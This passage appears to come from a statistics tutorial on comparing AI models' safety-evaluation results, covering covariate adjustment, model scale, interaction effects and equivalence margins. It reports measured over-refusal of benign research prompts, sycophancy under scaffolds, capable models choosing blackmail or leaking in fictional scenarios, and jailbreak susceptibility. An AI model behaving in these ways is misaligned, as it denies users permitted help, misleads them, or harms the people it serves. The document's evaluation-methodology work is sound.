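Both models receive the same prompts, so the difference of 10 percentage points needs no adjustment. If the analyst adds response length to the regression, the adjusted difference is zero. B is safer because it more often gives a brief refusal instead of a long answer, and adjusting for length removes that advantage. A developer who relied on the adjusted figure would see no reason to prefer B, even though B would produce 100 fewer harmful outputs per 1,000 severe prompts.

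The adjusted figure doesn't reliably show what would happen if B wrote answers as long as A's, either. B may write long answers only when the prompt's purpose is well disguised, while A writes them for all kinds of prompts. Comparing the two models' long answers would then mean comparing answers to different kinds of prompts, which introduces confounding into an evaluation that had none.

The same objection applies to adjusting for refusals, the number of tool calls or the length of a model's reasoning. In both phases of Ford and colleagues' study, Claude models refused most often, which contributed to their low harm ratings because refusals fall in the lowest category of the harm scale. Adjusting for refusal would remove part of what made those models less harmful. Ford and colleagues instead recommend reading harm ratings alongside refusal rates, which treats refusal as a second outcome.

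An experiment is a better way to test whether length matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared AI models trained on responses that state a refusal with models trained on responses that only explain the reasons for refusing. The models trained on explanations refused fewer harmless requests. To check whether length explained this, the researchers cut the explanations to one sentence and retrained the models. The advantage over training on refusal statements remained in all four model families tested.

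Filters raise a similar question about what belongs to the AI model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both have a perfect safety score of 1.00, but only because moderation in the developers' services blocked every attack prompt before it reached the AI model. The next best score was 0.89, for Claude Haiku 4.5. An analyst comparing services should count the filter as part of each service, but can't compare the underlying AI models by adjusting for the filter, because neither of the two top scorers answered any attack prompts.

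### Why two AI models cannot be compared at equal size

Scale usually means the number of parameters, the numerical values that an AI model learns in training. Each AI model has only one size, so a regression can't separate the effect of size from everything else that distinguishes two AI models. Scale would otherwise seem an obvious covariate, because developers choose it before training and it is often related to safety.

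Let b equal 1 for responses from B and 0 for responses from A, and let s be the base-10 logarithm of the parameter count. On severe prompts, the regression would be

logit(p) = α + βb + γs

The log-odds are α + γs_A for A and α + β + γs_B for B, so the gap between them is

β + γ(s_B − s_A)

The data determine this gap but not its two parts. For any number k, replacing γ with γ + k, β with β − k(s_B − s_A), and α with α − ks_A leaves every prediction the same.

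Suppose B has ten times as many parameters as A, so that s_B − s_A = 1. The observed gap on severe prompts is −0.54. It could come entirely from size (β = 0, γ = −0.54) or entirely from other differences (β = −0.54, γ = 0). B's training could also have made it more dangerous, with its size more than offsetting the increase (β = 0.46, γ = −1). All three explanations fit the gap exactly. R's `glm` function leaves one of the two coefficients blank, and the other is then unadjusted.

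The AI-model terms in the regression by Bonás and colleagues absorb all differences between the models, including size. This is a good way to isolate the effect of a system prompt, but if parameter count were added to the regression, its coefficient would be uninformative. Collecting more responses would not fix this, and neither would adding more AI models if each has its own term.

### Comparing families at equal size

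An analysis can adjust for size when it compares groups of models and each group contains several sizes, because a model's group then no longer determines its size. The models might be grouped by family, by training method, or by whether they are open-weight (anyone can download them) or closed.

In this invented example, each AI model in families F and G answers the same 1,000 prompts. The table gives the rates of harmful outputs.

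| Parameters | Family F | Family G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 26.9% | not made |
| 3 billion | 18.6% | 23.6% |
| 10 billion | 11.9% | 15.4% |
| 30 billion | 7.8% | 10.2% |
| 100 billion | not made | 6.3% |
| Average of the family's own AI models | 16.3% | 13.9% |

G's average is 2.4 percentage points lower, but G is worse at every size the two families share. Its average is lower because G includes a 100-billion-parameter model and has no very small one.

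A logistic regression with a family term and log parameter count gives a size coefficient of about −1.00 per tenfold increase and a family coefficient of about 0.30 for G. The analyst then predicts a rate for each family at the same sizes, as we did earlier when we relabelled A's prompts as B's. Over the three shared sizes, the average adjusted predictions are 12.8% for F and 16.4% for G, so G is worse by 3.6 pp. Including the smallest and largest sizes would give 3.8 pp, but two of the ten predictions would be for AI models that don't exist. The interval around either figure should be wide, since each family contributes only four AI models.

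This regression assumes that size has the same effect on the log-odds in both families. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of accuracy in many languages, relaxes that assumption by giving each family its own intercept and slope. Leaving out the terms for language, individual questions and the language of the test, its regression is

logit(p) = (β₀ + b₀) + (β₁ + b₁) × log parameters

where b₀ and b₁ are the family's departures from the overall intercept and slope. A safety evaluation could use the same formula. If the slopes differ, so does the gap between families at different sizes, and the analyst has to state the sizes to which a reported difference refers.

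### When the groups barely overlap

Suppose F had released only its two smallest AI models and G only its two largest. The regression would still run and give almost the same coefficients. At 30 billion parameters, it would predict 7.8% for F, so G, at 10.2%, would look 2.4 pp worse. But this prediction extends F's trend to ten times the size of its largest AI model. If F's rate had stopped falling at 3 billion parameters, it would still be 18.6% at 30 billion, and G would be 8.4 pp better.

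Both possibilities fit the data equally well. The confidence interval would not reveal the problem, because the software calculates it assuming that the trend continues.

Trends can be very different in real model families. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) reports that, on newly generated adversarial prompts, the share of safe responses in the Gemma-3 family fell from 93.8% at 1 billion parameters to 85.5% at 27 billion. On older, fixed benchmarks, where most AI models score close to the maximum, the gap between these two sizes was only 1.1 percentage points.

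Poor overlap can also distort adjustment for prompts, as it did in Kireyev's study of refusals and user engagement. In the raw data for Llama-2-13b-chat, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 16 percentage points. Adjusting for the content and riskiness of the prompts raised the estimate to 24.5 points (95% interval 12.9 to 36.1).

The AI model had refused 1,608 of the risky prompts and answered only 757. To estimate how refused users would have behaved after an answer, the method gives each answered conversation a weight of

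e / (1 − e)

where e is the estimated probability that the AI model would refuse such a prompt. The weight is 1 when e is 50%, 9 when it is 90%, and 49 when it is 98%, the highest value Kireyev allowed. Nearly half the conversations had a refusal probability above 90%. For these prompts, the result depended heavily on a few answered conversations with very large weights and on extrapolation from other prompts.

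Kireyev then dropped every conversation with a refusal probability below 10% or above 90%, and the estimate returned to 18.0 pp. Claude-1's gap similarly rose from 11 pp to 25.1 pp after adjustment, then fell to 12.6 pp after trimming. Kireyev concluded that the full adjustment over-corrects in both cases and left both AI models out of the main results. For Koala-13b, trimming barely changed the adjusted gap (from 3.1 to 3.5 pp), so that adjustment is much easier to trust.

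Trimming makes an estimate more credible by restricting the cases it covers. The 18.0 pp estimate applies only to prompts that Llama-2-13b-chat might have either refused or answered, not those it nearly always refuses. When comparing model families, the equivalent is to average only over the sizes they share, as we did for F and G. An analyst can check whether such a restriction is needed by listing each group's range of sizes, release dates and other covariates before fitting the regression.

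### Is scale a confounder or part of the comparison?

Whether to adjust for model scale depends on the decision the comparison is meant to inform. A company choosing between the largest AI models from F and G should compare 7.8% with 6.3% and prefer G. The extra parameters are part of the product, and it makes no difference to the company's users whether size or training made the product safer. An engineer whose hardware can run at most 30 billion parameters should compare 7.8% with 10.2% and prefer F. A researcher who wants to know which family has the better safety training would also compare them at equal sizes, because size is a confounder for that question. Even that comparison would not isolate safety training, since families also differ in data and architecture.

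Adjusting for capability, measured by tests of knowledge or reasoning, is harder to justify than adjusting for parameter count, because developers choose the parameter count before training, while capability is partly a result of training. If a training method makes AI models both more capable and safer, adjusting for capability may remove some of the benefit the researcher wants to measure, much as adjusting for response length did for B.

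A study of robot planning shows how much model scale can matter. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, asked AI models to plan tasks such as putting down a knife near a child. Among 18 open-weight models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, each tenfold increase in size raised the share of workable plans by 26.8 percentage points (pp) and the share of plans both workable and safe by 12.0 pp. The share that avoided danger, whether or not the plan worked, rose by only 4.5 pp.

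Zhang and colleagues found that these measures are linked by a simple approximation:

workable and safe ≈ workable × avoids danger

From Llama-3.2-3B to Llama-3.1-405B, the rate of workable plans rose from 0.5% to 52.5% and the rate of danger avoidance from 41.4% to 52.0%. The product of the two rates rose from 0.2% to 27.3%. If danger avoidance had stayed at 41.4%, the product would still have reached 21.7%, so better planning accounts for about four-fifths of the gain. That part of the gain is an improvement for a household that wants a robot to finish its tasks safely, but it isn't evidence that larger AI models are better at recognising danger.

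When a test counts harmful actions, low capability can make an AI model look safe. AgentHarm, for example, measures how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe, as Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. On such a test, an analyst might want to adjust for capability to separate unwillingness from incompetence, but measuring directly whether the agent tried would be better.

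### Measuring scale

Developers of closed AI models rarely publish parameter counts, so comparisons of closed and open-weight models, which are among the most common, generally cannot adjust for size. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 AI models 270 harmful instructions for a hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 closed models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of this 49-percentage-point gap would remain between models of equal size. Nakao and Takemoto left the closed models out of their regression because their parameter counts were not public.

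Some researchers use product tiers instead. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared Google's larger Gemini Pro models with the smaller Flash models on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Pro was more sycophantic than Flash in generation 2.5 (average score 1.94 vs. 1.71) but slightly less so in generation 3.0 (1.46 vs. 1.53). Tiers show only which model is larger, and they may also differ in training, so these results can't be used to estimate the effect of a tenfold increase in size.

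Even a published parameter count can be ambiguous, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. DeepSeek V3.2 has 685 billion parameters in total but only 37 billion active ones. These numbers differ by 1.27 on the base-10 logarithmic scale. At the rate found by Zhang and colleagues, that corresponds to a difference of 34 percentage points in workable plans.

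Researchers have not settled on one measure of model scale. Zhang and colleagues used total parameters to reflect the full capacity of each AI model, while *INCLUDE-2.0* used active parameters. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of how AI models respond to impossible programming requests, lists active counts but uses totals in its analysis. The active count better reflects the cost of running an AI model, and the total better reflects the memory it needs, so the choice depends on why size matters. If the reason is unclear, the analyst should fit the regression both ways and report both results.

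Training compute, the number of calculations used in training, also takes the amount of data into account. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, estimated it as

6 × parameters × training tokens

where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. An AI model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would have used about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. But this formula also needs figures that many developers keep secret, and Ren and colleagues could obtain estimates for only 21 of their 26 chat models.

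Outsiders can measure a capability score even for closed AI models. Ren and colleagues standardised the results of 12 benchmarks and combined them into the single score that captured the most variation between AI models, about 71% for chat models. This score does not depend on size alone. Llama-3 8B scored 1.10, while Falcon 40B, which has five times as many parameters, scored 0.54.

### Evidence on scale and safety

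Ren and colleagues examined whether developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing. They found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied were strongly correlated with capability. The rank correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge. On three sets of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around an AI model's safety training), more capable models did somewhat worse, with correlations from −0.28 to −0.43. The correlation for sycophancy was −0.67.

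Later studies suggest that these correlations depend on the behaviour tested and the AI models included. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general quality. Wang and colleagues measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. Among 21 AI models, the more capable ones were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. When they expanded the panel to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34 when the panel was expanded to 41. Both changes were uncertain enough to be consistent with no change.

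Wang and colleagues also compared developers after adjusting for capability. They ranked the AI models by safety and by capability, removed the part of the safety ranking that capability predicted, and tested whether developers still differed. Developer accounted for about 34% of the remaining variation in the blackmail and leaking test and 57% in the jailbreak test. This suggests that capability doesn't explain the differences between developers, although Wang and colleagues caution that some developers contributed few AI models with a narrow range of capability. Ranks don't measure how large the differences are. A logistic regression with developer and capability terms, with its predictions averaged over a shared range of capability, would estimate the differences in percentage points.

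Nakao and Takemoto reached nearly the opposite conclusion about families. Average violation rates were 80.7% for Llama, 64.4% for Gemma and 63.4% for Qwen. They fitted a linear regression to the rates of 45 open-weight models from four families, with log parameters and release date as covariates and a random effect for family. A one-standard-deviation increase in log parameters was associated with a 10.5 pp lower violation rate, and the same increase in release date with a 13.0 pp lower rate. With these adjustments, the estimated variation between families was zero.

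They describe this last result as suggestive because there were only four families. Limited overlap in release dates is another reason for caution. Meta released the general-purpose Llama models in the study in 2024, while Google's Gemma models date from 2025 or later. Using the regression to attribute much of Llama's poor record to age therefore requires assuming that a newer Llama would have improved at the same rate as other families.

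Nakao and Takemoto also fitted a logistic regression to all 12,150 individual responses, which gave a coefficient of −0.608 for size. Multiplying this by p(1−p) at the average rate of 69% gives a slope of about −13 percentage points. This is reasonably close to the linear result, but steeper because it describes a typical case rather than an average over AI models.

Al Hasan and Biswas concluded from 21 open-weight models that safety training matters more than size. Refusals of benign prompts rose only from 6.6% in Llama-2-7B to 8.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, and harmful compliance stayed below 0.12% across the Llama models. Qwen models consistently refused few benign prompts. But the evidence for stable differences between families is weak. Neither of their statistical tests was significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07 and 0.14), and the Llama comparison covers several generations at nearly the same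 size, so it can't show the effect of scale.

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) also found no relation between parameter count and refusals, this time for political prompts. Llama 8B refused most readily, while the larger Mixtral 8x7B had the lowest refusal rate, probably because its developers had applied little explicit safety training. Comparing models within a family avoids some of these differences in training, but the results still differ between families. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) measured features of how AI models word their refusals. These features differed by an average of only 2.4 pp between Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, but by 8.7 pp between Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion. Between those two Qwen3 models, the share of refusals with an apology or expression of regret rose from 14% to 61%.

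The effect of size can also depend on the prompts. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) measured how often AI models write code with security flaws. Size made little difference when the instructions were clear and complete, but larger models tended to write flawed code more often when the instructions were vague. The study presents this as an association, not an effect of size, because the models came from different families with different architectures, data and safety training.

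## What does one average difference hide?

An adjusted difference is an average over prompt categories, and often over several AI models. The effects it averages can vary in size and direction. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found both kinds of variation when testing scaffolds, which are programs that turn a request into one or more prompts for an AI model and assemble the responses into an answer.

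Gringras tested six AI models on 2,617 cases, both directly and through three scaffolds. ReAct lets the AI model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. The multi-agent scaffold adds a critic, a second copy of the AI model that reviews the first answer and may prompt a revision. Map-reduce splits the request into sub-questions, sends each to the AI model separately and combines the answers.

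The cases come from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, and a set of opinion questions for sycophancy. The fourth combines 125 dangerous and 375 harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench. A response to these prompts counts as safe if the AI model refuses a dangerous prompt or answers a harmless one. After exclusions, 60,112 responses remained. Gringras fitted a logistic regression with terms for scaffold, AI model and benchmark.

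| Condition | Safe responses | Odds ratio | Difference from direct prompting (95% interval) | Cases per extra failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 75.9% | 1 | 0 pp | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | 0.96 | −0.8 pp (−1.2 to −0.2) | 133 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | 0.95 | −0.8 pp (−1.5 to −0.2) | 119 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | 0.64 | −7.3 pp (−8.1 to −6.4) | 14 |

The odds ratios come from the regression, and the differences are unadjusted. Adjustment would barely change them, because each AI model answered almost the same cases under all four conditions. The odds ratio of 0.64 for map-reduce means the odds of a safe response fell by 36%, but the share of safe responses fell by only about a tenth, from 75.9% to 68.6%.

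### Effects that cancel out

The differences look much less uniform when Gringras reports them by benchmark.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 pp | −7.6 pp | −8.3 pp |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 pp | +4.1 pp | −19.3 pp |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 pp | +2.1 pp | +0.2 pp |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.2 pp | −0.5 pp | +6.7 pp |

The multi-agent average of −0.8 pp combines a substantial loss on BBQ with gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy. The BBQ figure also combines two kinds of questions. Some leave out the information needed to answer them, so the right answer is "unknown", while others supply it. With the critic, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on the questions without the information and fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on the questions with it. The critic probably made the AI models more reluctant to commit to an answer, which helps only on questions that lack the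 needed information.

For sycophancy under map-reduce, the average is close to zero because the AI models moved in opposite directions. The table shows the share of responses that resisted the user's opinion. Gringras excluded Gemini 3 Pro from this benchmark because a different Gemini model had answered the questions.

| AI model | Direct | Map-reduce | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 pp |
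| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 pp |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 pp |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 pp |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 pp |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 pp |

A developer who used Opus 4.6 and relied on the last row would expect no change but get one more sycophantic answer for every six questions. The changes for Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 are each more than five standard errors from zero, so sampling error can't explain them.

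Individual answers changed even more than these figures suggest. Of 2,473 matched pairs of answers, 336 changed from sycophantic to non-sycophantic and 330 changed the other way. The net gain is only 0.2 pp, even though 27% changed. Some would probably have changed if Gringras had simply asked the same question twice, but an average difference can't show how many because it measures only the net change.

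Gringras looked for an explanation of the opposite effects in the sub-questions that the AI models wrote under map-reduce. About half of Opus 4.6's sets of sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, compared with a quarter of Llama 4's. Across all five AI models, 75% of final answers were sycophantic when the sub-questions mentioned these details and 60% when they did not. The mentions are a plausible explanation, but the evidence is weak because the AI models write the sub-questions themselves. They may mention these details more often on questions where they were already likely to agree with the user.

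The large average loss under map-reduce also has more than one cause. Most sub-questions omitted the multiple-choice options, which reappeared only when the AI model combined the answers. When Gringras restored the options in 200 cases from BBQ and TruthfulQA, four AI models recovered 40% to 91% of the loss, but Llama 4 recovered none. Much of the −7.3 pp difference may therefore reflect missing answer options rather than weaker safety training.

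### Interactions in log-odds and in percentage points

Percentage-point effects can differ between categories even when the AI models don't respond differently to them. If the odds ratio is the same in every category, the percentage-point effect still varies with the base rate. Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, calls this a mechanical interaction because it comes from the shape of the logistic curve. In a conceptual interaction, one variable changes the effect of the other on the log-odds, and the interaction coefficient measures that change.

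For two yes/no variables, Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, define the interaction in probabilities as a difference between two differences. For the invented AI models A and B, this is

(B − A on severe prompts) − (B − A on mild prompts) = (20% − 30%) − (1% − 2%) = −9 pp

B's advantage is therefore 9 percentage points larger on severe prompts. Yet the regression's interaction coefficient has the opposite sign, at +0.16. This coefficient is the logarithm of the odds ratio on severe prompts (0.58) divided by the odds ratio on mild prompts (0.49), so B's advantage in log-odds is slightly smaller on severe prompts.

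We can separate the two kinds of interaction by supposing that B's odds ratio on severe prompts is also 0.49. A's odds on severe prompts are 0.43, so B's would be 0.21, a rate of 17.5%. B's advantage would then be 12.5 pp on severe prompts and 1 pp on mild ones, so the mechanical interaction is −11.5 pp. B's actual rate on severe prompts is 20%, which is 2.5 pp higher, so the conceptual interaction is +2.5 pp and the total is −9 pp.

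The two measures also differ in statistical significance. The 95% interval for the coefficient, calculated from the counts, runs from about −1.4 to 1.7. Because it includes zero, an analyst might drop the interaction term and report that B's advantage does not depend on severity. The interval for the interaction in probabilities runs from −16.1 to −1.9 pp and excludes zero. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, warned economists that the coefficient can have the opposite sign from the interaction in probabilities and that its significance test can be misleading. According to Norton and colleagues, a review of 13 economics journals found 72 articles from 1980 to 2000 with interaction terms in regressions of this kind, and none interpreted the coefficient correctly.

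The logistic curve can change the size of an effect but not its direction. Without an interaction term, a scaffold with an odds ratio below 1 must lower the rate of safe responses for every AI model. Map-reduce's odds ratio of 0.64 would lower the rate on the sycophancy questions from 49% to 38% for Opus 4.6 and from 11% to 7% for Llama 4. Llama 4's rate instead rose to 30%, which can't be a mechanical interaction. Gringras also found overwhelming evidence that the scaffolds' odds ratios differed across the six AI models.

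Averaging the interactions would also hide how they vary. In one of Simonsohn's examples, an interaction is +11 pp over one range of a variable and −8 pp over another, and the average of +1.5 pp describes neither. Simonsohn cites the economist William Greene's proposal to plot the effect at every value instead. With a few prompt categories, a table of the difference in each category serves the same purpose.

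Whether to use the coefficient or the percentage points depends on the question. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, presents them as two definitions of interaction, one using odds ratios and the other using probabilities. Simonsohn recommends percentage points for applied questions and the coefficient for questions about underlying mechanisms. A developer deciding where to replace A with B should therefore use the 1 pp and 10 pp differences. A researcher studying whether B's safety training works less well on severe prompts might prefer the coefficient, but that choice assumes log-odds are the right scale for measuring the training's effect. In this example, the coefficient is far too uncertain to answer that question.

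### Refusals of harmless and dangerous prompts

A more basic problem is that an average refusal rate counts mistaken and appropriate refusals together. This makes the average badly misleading for two of the AI models that Weidener and colleagues tested.

| AI model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
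| Difference | 88.5 pp | 43.0 pp | 13.6 pp | 48.3 pp |

Kimi K2.6 refused about twice as often as Grok 4.20 overall, but the largest part of the 48.3 pp difference in the last column comes from refusals of ordinary research. Kimi K2.6 refused benign requests almost as often as dual-use ones, whereas Grok 4.20 distinguished between the tiers far better. The overall difference therefore doesn't show that Kimi K2.6 was much more careful.

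Weidener and colleagues measure this ability with Youden's J, the dual-use refusal rate minus the benign refusal rate. A perfect score is 1, and an AI model that refuses both kinds of prompt equally often scores 0. Grok 4.20 scored highest of the 19 AI models, at 0.787, and Kimi K2.6 scored 0.038.

J is better than an average refusal rate for this purpose, but it gives failures to refuse and needless refusals equal weight. Grok 4.20 failed to refuse 18.3% of dual-use prompts, compared with 4.7% for Kimi K2.6. On 100 dual-use and 100 benign prompts, Kimi K2.6 would therefore make 13.6 fewer failures to refuse but 88.5 more needless refusals. It would be the better choice only if one failure to refuse did more than 6.5 times as much harm as one needless refusal, which is a reasonable assumption for some biological requests but not for others.

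The score also depends on which dangerous prompts the evaluator uses. Nemotron 3 Super scored 0.064 with the dual-use tier but 0.889 with the 15 prompts that any well-aligned AI model should refuse. It refused obviously dangerous prompts but answered most dual-use prompts that had a legitimate research framing. The two refusal rates behind J are more informative than J alone.

Changes between versions of the same AI model can mislead in the same way. The overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, mostly because the newer version refused more benign prompts. The rate rose by 43.3 pp on benign prompts and 4.7 pp on borderline ones, and stayed at 100% on dual-use ones. J fell from 0.667 to 0.234, although the higher overall refusal rate might look like a safety improvement.

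In Gringras's study, map-reduce lowered Llama 4's refusals of dangerous prompts from 94.4% to 83.2% (from 118 to 104 of 125), but its combined score for dangerous and harmless prompts on XSTest and OR-Bench rose by about 9 pp. The published figures imply that its needless refusals fell by about 16 pp, and this benchmark has three times as many harmless prompts as dangerous ones. The combined score therefore shows an improvement in safety, although Llama 4 became less cautious with both kinds of prompt.

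### When is a difference large enough to matter?

Gringras translates percentage points into the number of cases per extra failure, which medical researchers call the number needed to harm:

cases per extra failure = 1 / difference in failure rates

For map-reduce this is 1/0.073, or about 14. The number is easy to understand, but it has three weaknesses. First, it loses the direction of the effect if the formula drops the sign, as Gringras's does. On XSTest and OR-Bench, that formula gives 15 for map-reduce, although the scaffold prevented about one failure per 15 cases there. Second, its interval is awkward when the difference may be zero. The wider of the two intervals for A and B, −11.2 to 0.2 pp, runs from one harmful output avoided per 9 prompts, through infinity, to one added per 500. Third, the 14 counts biased answers, false beliefs, sycophancy and mistaken refusals as equally serious.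 Similarly, Gringras treats the benchmark-level results as primary because each benchmark defines safety differently.

The share of variance explained can make an important difference look trivial. In Gringras's data, the choice of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variance in outcomes and the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. But yes/no outcomes vary so much from case to case that even the 7.3 pp gap between map-reduce and direct prompting explains only about 0.7% of the variance in outcomes when those two conditions are pooled. The drop was much larger for DeepSeek V3.2 on TruthfulQA, where map-reduce lowered accuracy by 37.8 pp.

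Statistical significance is also a poor guide to importance, because even a tiny difference can be significant in a large evaluation. To show that a difference is too small to matter, an analyst can choose an equivalence margin in advance and check whether the 90% interval lies inside it. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin.

Gringras chose a margin of 2 pp as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision about deployment. The 90% interval is −1.2 to −0.3 pp for ReAct and −1.4 to −0.3 pp for the multi-agent scaffold. Both effects are therefore significantly different from zero but small enough to count as equivalent to no change. Without Opus 4.6, neither effect is significant, but their sizes hardly change (−0.5 and −0.75 pp), so a conclusion based on size is more stable here than one based on significance.

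Equivalence on average doesn't imply equivalence in each category. Only 4 of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark met the 2 pp margin. The multi-agent scaffold met it on XSTest and OR-Bench but not on BBQ, where its interval was −8.6 to −6.5 pp. Its overall result therefore doesn't show that it is harmless in a product that answers questions about people.

A fixed margin also means different things at different base rates, as Gringras acknowledges. If 70% of responses are safe, a fall of 2 pp raises the failure rate from 30% to 32%. If 98% are safe, the same fall doubles the failure rate from 2% to 4%. The critic's effect on the BBQ questions without enough information was only 1.8 pp, inside the margin, but it reduced wrong answers by more than half, from 3.2% to 1.4%.

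### Rare and severe harms

For very rare harms, a ratio is often more informative than a difference. Suppose one AI model gives usable instructions for a serious crime on 1 in 100,000 prompts and another does so on 4 in 100,000. The difference is 0.003 pp, far inside any margin an evaluator would set for ordinary benchmarks. But the second model gives these instructions four times as often, and in a product that receives 10 million prompts a day, it would do so 300 more times a day. An equivalence margin for such a harm should be a ratio or a maximum number of additional harmful outputs, because a margin of 2 pp would allow the rate to rise about 2,000-fold.

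The ratio is still hard to interpret without a base rate, since an increase from one in a billion to four in a billion is also fourfold. It is hard to estimate, too, when harms are rare. If testers gave each AI model 100,000 prompts and found one harmful output from the first and four from the second, chance could easily explain the difference. A reliable estimate requires either far more prompts or a test that concentrates on the prompts most likely to produce harmful outputs.

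Severity matters as well as frequency, but a yes/no outcome leaves it out. On dual-use prompts, Weidener and colleagues report similar refusal rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro (17.0%) and MiniMax M2.7 (14.0%), a difference of 3 pp. Full compliance differed by 48.5 pp, with MiniMax M2.7 complying fully with 64.7% of the prompts and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 16.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied partially with another 64.3%, leaving out substantive parts of the answer or adding explicit caveats.

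Partial compliance can be as dangerous as full compliance, because a response full of warnings can still contain the one step that a malicious user lacks. To compare severity, judges would have to rate how much each response would help someone cause harm. The analyst could then calculate an adjusted difference for each level of severity, so that a fall in minor failures would not offset a rise in the worst ones.

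## What if the evaluation prompts do not resemble real use?

An average adjusted prediction describes only the prompts that the analyst averages over. B's advantage of 5.5 pp over A applies to a set of prompts that is half mild and half severe, a mix that few products receive. In statistics, the target population is the set of cases someone wants to draw a conclusion about, such as all the prompts that users will send to a chatbot next month.

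To apply the test results to a target population, an analyst keeps the predicted rates for each category and changes the weights:

adjusted difference = Σ w_c × (B's rate in category c − A's rate in category c)

The weight w_c is category c's share of the target population, and the weights add up to 1. To apply these weights in the five-step calculation, the analyst copies a sample of target prompts in step 2 instead of the test prompts.

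The weighted average difference always lies between the smallest and largest category differences. For A and B, the category differences are −10 and −1 pp, so B has the lower rate under any mix of mild and severe prompts. When the category differences have opposite signs, the mix determines which AI model looks better. For example, Gringras's multi-agent scaffold changed the share of safe responses by −7.6 to +4.1 pp depending on the benchmark, so its average effect could be harmful or beneficial depending on how the benchmarks are weighted.

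### When 99% of prompts are mild

Suppose 99% of the prompts a product receives are mild. A's rate is then 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 30% = 2.28%, and B's is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20% = 1.19%. The difference shrinks from −5.5 to −1.1 percentage points, or from 55 fewer harmful outputs per 1,000 prompts to 11.

The new weights also change the uncertainty, because each category's variance is multiplied by the square of its weight. The standard error is now 0.85 pp, and the 95% interval, −2.8 to +0.6 pp, includes zero. The interval is wide mainly because B answered only 200 mild prompts, producing two harmful outputs. Those 200 responses account for two-thirds of the variance, while all 1,000 severe prompts account for 0.2%. If B were tested on 2,000 mild prompts and produced harmful outputs at the same rate, the interval would narrow to between −2.1 pp and just below zero.

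Testers rarely know the real mix exactly, so they should repeat the calculation for several plausible mixes.

| Share of severe prompts | A's rate | B's rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.0% | 10.5% | −5.5 pp | −9.1 to −1.9 pp |
| 20% | 7.6% | 4.8% | −2.8 pp | −4.7 to −0.9 pp |
| 10% | 4.8% | 2.9% | −1.9 pp | −3.6 to −0.2 pp |
| 5% | 3.4% | 1.95% | −1.45 pp | −3.1 to +0.2 pp |
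| 1% | 2.28% | 1.19% | −1.1 pp | −2.8 to +0.6 pp |

The interval excludes zero if severe prompts make up at least about 7% of use. A developer who is unsure whether the share is 1% or 5% does not need the exact figure, because either way B is probably safer, but the test included too few mild prompts to be sure.

### Reweighting the gap between providers

The three risk tiers of *RefusalBench* contain equal numbers of prompts, so a plain average gives each tier a weight of one-third. With these weights, Anthropic's AI models refused 60.8 pp more often than the others. A product for biologists would probably receive far more benign requests than dangerous ones. With a hypothetical mix of 95% benign, 4% borderline and 1% dual-use prompts, Anthropic's models would refuse 46.3% of requests and the others 13.2%, a gap of 33.2 pp. Across all possible mixes of the three tiers, the gap would range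 from 30.9 pp to 76.6 pp.

The new weights also make the result depend more on a single AI model. Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts more than twice as often as Anthropic's other three models. Leaving out Opus 4.7 lowers the equally weighted gap only from 61 to 57 pp, but it lowers the reweighted gap from 33 to 23 pp.

These calculations use the observed rate in each tier, which a regression reproduces only if it includes interaction terms between provider and tier. The odds ratio between Anthropic and the others is about 5 in the benign tier and 68 in the borderline tier. A regression on provider and tier without these terms, fitted to the same rates, has a single odds ratio of 22 for all three tiers. The table compares the gaps this regression predicts with the observed gaps.

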